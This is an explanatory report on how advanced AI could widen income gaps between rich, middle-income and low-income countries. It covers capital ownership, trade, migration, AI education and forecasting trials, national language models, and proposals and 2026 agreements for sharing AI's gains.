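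If most income goes to the owners of machines, a country's income depends on what its people own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that this would slow or end the catching-up of poorer countries. A new machine can now add a great deal to output in a country such as Viet Nam because it makes workers there more productive, but a robot that needs no workers would add about as much anywhere. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly match how much capital each had per person when the change came.

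Suppose people in a rich country each earn a wage of $5,000 a year after AGI and own $200,000 of capital, while people in a poorer country earn the same wage and own $20,000. If capital returns 20 percent a year, their incomes are $45,000 and $9,000, a ratio of 5. If both countries reinvest half of their returns, their capital grows by 10 percent a year. After 20 years, incomes are about $274,000 and $32,000, and the ratio is 8.6 and still rising towards 10, the ratio of their capital. People in the poorer country fall further behind those in the rich one, even though their own incomes more than triple.

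The gap would widen further if the richer country saved more or invested better. Trammell and Patel think large investors would earn higher returns, partly because many AI companies are private and closed to small savers. However, countries that do not build AI can still own AI capital. A Brazilian pension fund, for example, can buy shares in a listed American company.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this argument holds only if AI and robots replace all labour, returns on capital stay high, and the world is stable enough for families to keep their wealth for generations. Owners might well lose some of that wealth to taxes, war or an AI system that nobody controls.

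The government of a poorer country would find it difficult to share the gains even if it wanted to. Few of the profits would be made there, and owners could move their investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that if capital returns 5 percent a year and its owners invest only in the lower-taxed of two countries, that country will have twice as much capital as its neighbour after about a decade. With a 100 percent return, this would take a year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's, because they would not need skilled local workers.

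A government could afford to support displaced workers only if they were a small share of the workforce. If half of the 1.8 million people in Philippine outsourcing lost their jobs and the government paid each of them $5,000 a year, it would spend $4.5 billion, about 1 percent of the country's output of roughly $500 billion. If AGI replaced all of the country's 50 million or so workers, the same payment would cost $250 billion. AGI would also raise output, but the government could use the gains only if it could tax whoever received them.

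### When other people no longer need your work

Rich countries have so far had selfish reasons to care how poorer ones are doing, since they buy clothes from Bangladesh and hire nurses from the Philippines. Carvalho makes a related argument about social classes, that ordinary people have had some bargaining power because owners have always needed workers and rulers have needed soldiers. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for public schools and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho compares this worst case to colonialism, which displaced the skills and ways of life of indigenous societies.

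In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) apply similar reasoning to the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer regions. Colonial powers needed the labour of the people they exploited, but an economy run by AGI might need only land and minerals from these regions, and could obtain them with little local help. Lechuga López and Lara call this a move from exploitation to irrelevance.

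They also describe how exclusion could begin before machines can do all work. If an AI system decided who gets loans in Lima, a street vendor who deals in cash would be refused for having no records to check. Without a loan, the business would stay small and produce no records, so the next application would fail too. The vendor would be excluded from credit even though nobody had replaced them and their food was as good as before.

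Lechuga López and Lara do not test this hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. In Bangladesh, algorithms that used mobile phone data to identify poor people for assistance had serious shortcomings, according to the World Bank. But instant-payment systems such as Pix in Brazil and UPI in India can give street vendors the records that lenders want. Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures and consider an exaggerated version of the present the most plausible. In that future, rich people in Lagos or Lima would stay connected to the world economy, while many of their neighbours would not.

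Countries that others do not need may still have power over them. Trammell and Patel argue that the ability to cause damage also lets people demand a share. India and Pakistan would still have nuclear weapons even if nobody wanted their exports, though better missile defences could make those weapons less useful.

### The permanent periphery

*Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes what falling behind might look like for a country whose economy keeps growing. Leicht starts from a fear common in San Francisco, that AI will create a permanent underclass of people without a stake in it. Americans have some protection, because they can vote for the government that regulates the AI companies and share in the taxes those companies pay. Foreigners can do neither, but they would still face AI-assisted criminals and cheaper competitors, whether or not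 they used much AI themselves.

They might also get the best models late. When compute is short or a model is dangerous, American companies and officials have reasons to serve Americans first, as the June 2026 directive showed. Leicht fears that even a regular delay of two months would add up in cybersecurity or financial trading, where success depends on having better AI than an opponent.

If a leading country's income grew by 20 percent a year and a follower's by 3 percent, the follower would fall far behind even though its income was growing.

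| Year | Follower's income per person | Leader's income per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 5 |
| 5 | $11,600 | $124,000 | 11 |
| 10 | $13,400 | $310,000 | 23 |
| 20 | $18,100 | $1,917,000 | 106 |

After 20 years, people in the follower country are 81 percent richer, which is fairly good growth by today's standards. But their average income is now less than 1 percent of the leading country's. If people in the leading country wanted a little more of something in limited supply, such as copper or land by the sea, they could easily outbid everyone else. If the follower had grown by 10 percent a year, as the fastest East Asian economies did, the ratio of average incomes would still have reached 28. Amodei's dream scenario would have kept the ratio at 5 but not reduced it.

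Leicht is mainly concerned with middle powers, many of which are rich. He warns that countries such as France or Japan could shut out American AI to protect their own industries, get used to second-rate technology and find it increasingly painful to let American AI back in. He mentions only briefly that low- and middle-income countries face a harder task in many ways and have fewer valuable assets that they could misuse. His account of how a country can grow and still lose influence applies to Indonesia as well as to Germany. Bolivia could not afford to attempt self-sufficiency, so his warning about it matters less there.

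### Middle-income and low-income countries compared

The argument about AGI usually concerns middle-income countries in particular. They have more to lose than low-income ones in the near term, because more of their people work in offices and export industries. Many people in low-income countries grow much of their own food, and would keep doing so even if nobody else wanted their labour.

But middle-income countries are also much better placed to use AI than low-income countries. They account for about 40 percent of ChatGPT use and low-income countries for less than 1 percent, according to the World Bank. Excluding China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, use per person is at least six times as high in middle-income countries. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and these countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data centre capacity. In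 sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine out of ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text, the World Bank reports.

Which group does worse depends on whether the losses or the gains are larger, as two hypothetical countries show.

| | Middle-income country | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Office exports, share of output | 8% | 2% |
| Share of the economy that AI makes 10% more productive | 30% | 5% |
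| Change in output if AI takes over half of the exports | −1% | −0.5% |
| Change in output if AI takes over a quarter of the exports | +1% | 0% |

Capable robots would make low wages much less of an advantage for both low-income and middle-income countries, but middle-income countries would still have more capital, more engineers and better electricity grids. They could therefore suffer the larger shock and still end up richer than low-income countries. The claim that middle-income countries in particular would be left behind fits the Philippines in the next decade better than it fits the whole group under AGI.

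### What could soften the loss

Falling prices would help anyone who still had an income. Suppose a Mexican household earns and spends $5,000 a year, a fifth of it on things such as medicine and phone services, which AI makes 80 percent cheaper. The same purchases would cost $4,200, so the household would be better off unless its income fell by more than 16 percent. If robots cut prices by 80 percent on three-fifths of its spending, it could lose up to 48 percent of its income without becoming poorer. But poor households spend a large part of their money on food, which needs land and may not become much cheaper.

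Comparative advantage is another reason to expect poorer countries to keep trading. Suppose AI and robots can use one unit of compute to make either 100 shirts or 100 business reports, while a worker in Dhaka can make 10 shirts or write one report in a day. Machines are better at both, but the worker still gains from trade. A shirt and a report take the machines the same amount of compute, so the worker can spend the day making 10 shirts and exchange them for 10 reports, instead of writing one.

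The same example shows the limits of this argument. If better robots make 200 shirts with each unit of compute, the worker's 10 shirts buy only five reports. The worker is still better off than without trade, but gets fewer reports than before. Comparative advantage implies only that Viet Nam would earn more by trading than in isolation. It already earns far more than it would in isolation, so its income could still fall. Restrepo adds that a country with abundant compute would do some of every essential kind of work itself, and so set the prices. The World Bank expects AI to shift comparative advantage towards countries with plenty of capital.

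Some customers will pay to have a human do the work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers whether people would spend most of their money on concerts and other things that only humans can provide if machines made everything else plentiful. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now about half a percent of US output. If that output grew 38-fold, as the leader's does in the example above, and the share stayed the same, those wages would be nearly $6 trillion a year. If a tenth of that went to performers and guides in poorer countries, they would earn more than the whole Philippine economy produces today.

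Trammell doubts that this would keep workers' share of income high, because people have limited time and an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on entertainment provided by AI. People already spend far more on films than on live theatre.

Land and minerals would stay scarce even if labour did not, which could help Chile or Indonesia. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, by Trammell and Patel's figure, and foreigners own much of what lies in poorer countries, including about half of the resources in South Africa. If the resource share rose to 20 percent and middle-income countries other than China owned half of the resources, those countries would receive 10 percent of world income from them, while having more than half of the world's people. Trammell and Patel think the resource share could eventually approach 100 percent, once robots and solar panels filled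 the available space, but perhaps not for a long time.

Migration has long let people from poorer countries earn rich-country wages, and the money they send home supports many families in the Philippines and Mexico. AGI would make more people want to move but reduce the demand for migrants. Suppose a rich country of 100 million people shares out $2 trillion a year of AI income, or $20,000 each. If it admitted 25 million newcomers on equal terms, everyone's payment would fall to $16,000. Today a migrant's work can offset such a cost, but if machines did nearly all the work, existing citizens would gain less from opening the border.

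## What governments and international bodies have tried, 2020 to 2026

By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, according to the World Bank. Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. Countries that do not lead in AI mainly have to choose how much to build themselves and how much to buy from abroad. Researchers and officials have also proposed ways to share the gains between countries, but these have made much less progress.

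### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt tools to their own languages, laws and working conditions. It expects this second step to bring the largest benefits. Building frontier models to advance the technology should come much later, if at all, and few countries can afford it.

Adaptation matters because AI tools can fail in unfamiliar places. One medical system, trained on data from rich countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which screened for an eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. The Bank is especially hopeful about "small AI", which does one narrow job and can run on a phone without an internet connection. One such model, Nuru, diagnosed diseased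 leaves better than agricultural advisers did.

This advice suits today's AI better than AGI. A much more capable model might learn Nigerian medical practice from a few documents. That would make adaptation cheaper for Nigerian hospitals but also leave Nigerian software developers with less to sell.

### Being able to switch suppliers

The World Bank argues against "AI sovereignty", meaning building every part of the supply chain at home. Doing so would be extremely expensive, a national data centre would still need foreign chips, and the country would miss the savings that come from serving a world market. The Bank would rather have countries buy from several other countries and make sure they can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything. It bases this approach on the payment systems UPI and Pix, which connect many competing banks and apps to one shared network.

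Say a ministry pays a foreign company $10 million a year for AI, and the company raises the price to $15 million. A rival offers the same service for $11 million, which would save the ministry $20 million over five years. If the ministry's software works with both suppliers, moving might cost $2 million, so it switches. If moving would mean rebuilding its software for $30 million, it stays and pays the higher price.

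The Bank acknowledges that products from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting rules. Switching suppliers also offers little protection when they all depend on the same chipmaker.

### Trials in Ghana, Sierra Leone and India

Most of the evidence that AI tools can work in poorer countries comes from small trials. The World Bank's report highlights two of the trials below, both in lower-middle-income countries. Google ran the third in a low-income country.

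| Trial | Income group | Who took part | Cost or equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rori maths tutor, Ghana, 2023 | Lower-middle | 477 students in 11 schools | About $5 per student a year | Scores up 0.36 standard deviations |
| Monsoon forecast, Telangana, India, 2022 | Lower-middle | Farmers in 250 villages | Very low cost per farmer | Food consumption up 7% |
| Gemini in maths lessons, Sierra Leone, 2025 | Low | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | One device for every two students | Scores up 0.26 standard deviations |

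A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a gain of 0.36 to about the 64th.

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori, a math tutor that students use through WhatsApp on cheap phones. Students at five schools used it for an hour a week during study periods, while students at six other schools did not. Over about seven months, the students with Rori improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test, and those without it improved by 2.1.

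The true effect of the software could be considerably smaller. Students who used Rori got an extra hour of maths a week, and some of the gain may come from the extra practice. About 30 percent of the Rori students missed the final test, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers also assigned whole schools to Rori but analysed the students as if they had assigned each one separately. If a tenth of the variation in progress came from differences between schools, the margin of error would more than double and the result would be only borderline significant. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* sets out plans for a larger trial.

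The Sierra Leone trial had a stronger design. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in half the classrooms used its AI model in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had the same number of lessons, so extra time cannot explain the gain. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the effect could be tiny or very large.

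Google DeepMind (2026) equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies students in poorer countries normally gain about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, which is partly why the result sounds so impressive. Google estimates that students who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one below gained only 0.06.

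How schools use the software may matter as much as the software itself. *One Click Away* (2026), a study of 18 middle schools in the US state of Tennessee, found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students there seldom used the AI tutor, while in Sierra Leone teachers planned lessons around it and 69 percent of students used it for at least 12 hours.

For *The value of forecasts* (2025), Burlig, Jina and colleagues gave farmers in Telangana a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would begin. An early monsoon usually means better harvests. Farmers who had expected the monsoon before the forecast date planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers without the forecast, and those who had expected it later planted 21 percent more. Farm profits did not clearly rise for any group, partly because of floods that July, and they fell among the farmers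 who planted less. But families who received the forecast ate better on average.

The World Bank calls this an AI forecast and mentions savings of up to $560 per farmer. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* credits recent advances in weather modelling and puts the forecast's accuracy over the past 50 years at about 73 percent. The trial is therefore better evidence for good forecasts than for AI. The 7 percent average rise in food consumption is a better guide to the forecast's value than the largest saving.

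### From better lessons to national growth

A successful trial is weak evidence that a country will grow faster. If a tutor eventually raised each student's earnings by 3 percent, and every year's school-leavers made up 2.5 percent of the workforce, a quarter of workers would have benefited after ten years. Average earnings would be only about 0.75 percent higher, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. The benefit would be larger after 40 years, but AGI might have changed the value of those skills by then.

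Trials also don't measure effects on people outside them. If one farmer grows more cotton because of a forecast, the price hardly changes, but if farmers across a whole state do, the price may fall. A trial in Ghana compares Ghanaian students only with one another. If students in rich countries gain as much from AI, Ghana's income can rise without catching up to theirs. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find.

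### National and regional models

Several countries have built or adapted their own language models, partly because existing models can cost more to use in their languages. AI companies charge by the token, and models trained mostly on English tend to split other languages into more tokens. If a question and its answer take 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in Burmese, the Burmese speaker pays three times as much.

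India has been the most ambitious of the middle-income countries outside China. In 2024 it approved a national AI programme of about $1.2 billion over five years, or roughly 80 cents per Indian in total. That is enough to support models for Indian languages but not to compete with the leading American companies. The Indian company Sarvam AI has trained models from scratch using computing power subsidised by the government.

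Projects in Latin America and Southeast Asia have taken the cheaper approach of building on published models. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, builds on a model from the American company Meta. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION, a Singaporean government project, has used models from Google, Meta and China's Alibaba at different times. The World Bank recommends this kind of switching and finds that models like these sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global ones. But their developers still rely on foreign companies to keep publishing good models.

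### Self-sufficiency or dependence

Leicht warns that self-sufficiency deepens a country's decline because protection spreads from one industry to the next. Once a government shields its own AI companies, other businesses have to use weaker AI, so their costs fall more slowly than those of foreign competitors, and they need protection too. Suppose frontier AI cuts costs abroad by 10 percent a year, while the domestic substitute cuts them by 6 percent. If domestic and foreign goods cost the same at the start, domestic goods would cost about 54 percent more after ten years. Opening the market in year ten would therefore hurt much more than opening it in year one.

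South Korea and Taiwan also protected new industries and later competed successfully abroad. Leicht replies that they were growing faster than the rest of the world, unlike ageing middle powers such as France and Japan today. That reply is less convincing for India, which is young and growing quickly. A large domestic market also gives Indian companies more customers to learn from. Leicht's warning is more persuasive for a small country with few engineers.

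Dependence has its own drawbacks. A country that ran its hospitals or banks on Anthropic's best models would have lost access to those models under the June 2026 directive, with no say in the decision. Leicht also mentions the episode, but treats it as a reason to secure access through a deal with the United States rather than to build alternatives.

A country can use the best foreign AI and keep a fallback, such as an open-weight model on chips it already owns. Suppose being cut off from foreign AI for a month would cost the country $3 billion without a fallback and $500 million with one. If the fallback costs $200 million a year to maintain, it is worth having whenever the chance of such a cut-off is above 8 percent a year. A fallback is much cheaper than self-sufficiency and could handle most of the same tasks.

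### Trading power, minerals and skills for access

Leicht suggests that countries offer American AI companies the data-centre sites, electricity, money and public tolerance that the companies are short of. In exchange, the countries would ask for guaranteed access to the models that run there. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose the use of computing power it had already paid for. But a contract with a company does not stop the company's government from issuing an order, as the June directive showed. The host's best protection may be its control of the electricity supply.

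Such a deal can require a lot of electricity from the host. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 438,000 households that each use 2,000. If it held 50,000 chips and the government negotiated the use of 5 percent of them, the country would get the use of 2,500, about a quarter of the number needed to give 50 million people a chatbot in the earlier example. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a huge American-run data centre campus and expected advanced chips in return. But it has plenty of energy and money to invest, and few middle-income countries could offer as much.

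Minerals give some countries more bargaining power. Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in 2020, which forced companies to refine it there. The government reports that exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Most nickel goes into steel and batteries, not AI hardware, but the same approach could work for other metals. However, Chinese companies own most of Indonesia's refining capacity, so much of the profit goes abroad. A ban also only gives a country leverage if buyers cannot easily go elsewhere. Bolivia has some of the world's largest lithium deposits but produces little, so for now it has almost nothing to withhold.

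Malaysia has relied on its skills in the chip industry. After decades of assembling chips for foreign companies, it has begun to design them, and the Malaysian company SkyeChip launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. Malaysia still depends on foreign factories to make such chips. The World Bank estimates that developing countries, including China, supply about half of the world's exports of goods for building AI systems, so others could try to follow Malaysia. But this would take many years, and AI may change chip design in the meantime.

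Small countries could also share computing power. If ten countries each needed 1,000 chips at peak but only 300 on average, they would have to buy 10,000 in total to be independent. If their peaks came at different times, a shared pool of 4,000 might be enough. At $30,000 per chip, that would save $180 million. The World Bank favours combining regional pools like this with open models. The countries would have to agree on who gets priority in a crisis, and the others would depend on the country that hosts the chips.

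### Sharing the gains

None of these strategies gives a country a claim on profits earned elsewhere. The best-known proposal for that is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put forward in 2020. Under it, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, defined as a share of world output. Companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, and brings them goodwill.

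The amounts depend on the schedule. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on profits above that. The table shows what one company would pay in a year if the money went only to people in low- and middle-income countries, or only to people in low-income countries.

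| Company's annual profit | Payment | Per person, low- and middle-income countries | Per person, low-income countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.12 | $1 |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $1.60 | $14 |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | $37 | $326 |
| $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | $319 | $2,800 |

The clause would therefore do almost nothing at the level of profit in the first row. It could make a large difference to the poorest countries after AGI, but by then a company with profits equal to a tenth of world output might be powerful enough to ignore it. The company could also reinvest its earnings so that it reported little profit, or its government could block payments abroad. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent.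 It dropped the limit when it reorganised in 2025.

Governments can tax AI companies without relying on their goodwill, but they need other governments to cooperate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. They also agreed that countries where the largest multinationals have customers could tax a quarter of the profits above a 10 percent margin. If an AI company made $160 billion in profit on $400 billion in revenue, $120 billion would be above that margin, and its customers' countries could tax $30 billion of it. If 2 percent of its sales were in the Philippines, the Philippine government could tax $600 million. At a rate of 25 percent it would collect $150 million, or about $1.30 per Filipino.

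The United States withdrew its support in January 2025, before the second part took effect. Acting alone is risky too. India taxed foreign companies' online advertising revenue for almost nine years, but abolished the tax in April 2025 during trade talks with Washington.

Another option is to share computing power instead of money. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global AI fund for developing countries with a target of $3 billion, or about 44 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. If half of it bought chips at $30,000 each, developing countries other than China would get 50,000, or one for every 108,000 people. The earlier example of a national chatbot required one chip for every 5,400 people. The fund could support researchers and public services, but it could not make up for the loss of an export industry.

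### What governments have agreed

On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration on frontier AI, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration's first commitment is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The six governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. All six countries are high-income, though others may still join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not.

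The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised ways to shut AI systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It says AI should be widely available to all, but it gives no country a right to use a particular model.

Poorer countries played a larger part in a summit on AI safety in Barbados two weeks later. Participants proposed regional pools of chips paid for by governments, businesses and charities, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's final statement urged all three groups to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and develop AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use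 AI on its own terms.

At the close of the summit on November 23, Guterres called on UN members to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that two new UN bodies should help: a dialogue in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives all of them the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This matters to middle-income countries because, as the World Bank finds, most international efforts outside the UN underrepresent them. But the UN framework would deal mainly with safety, and safety measures alone would not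 prevent a country from losing its export income.

None of these three initiatives is legally binding, and a government that ignores the Paris Call faces no penalty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does bind countries that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not access to AI or a share of its profits. India's programme has a government budget, but the regional chip pools are still a proposal and the $3 billion for the UN fund is a target. The strongest rules are national ones that restrict access. For example, an exporter that ships advanced chips without an American licence can face heavy fines or criminal charges.
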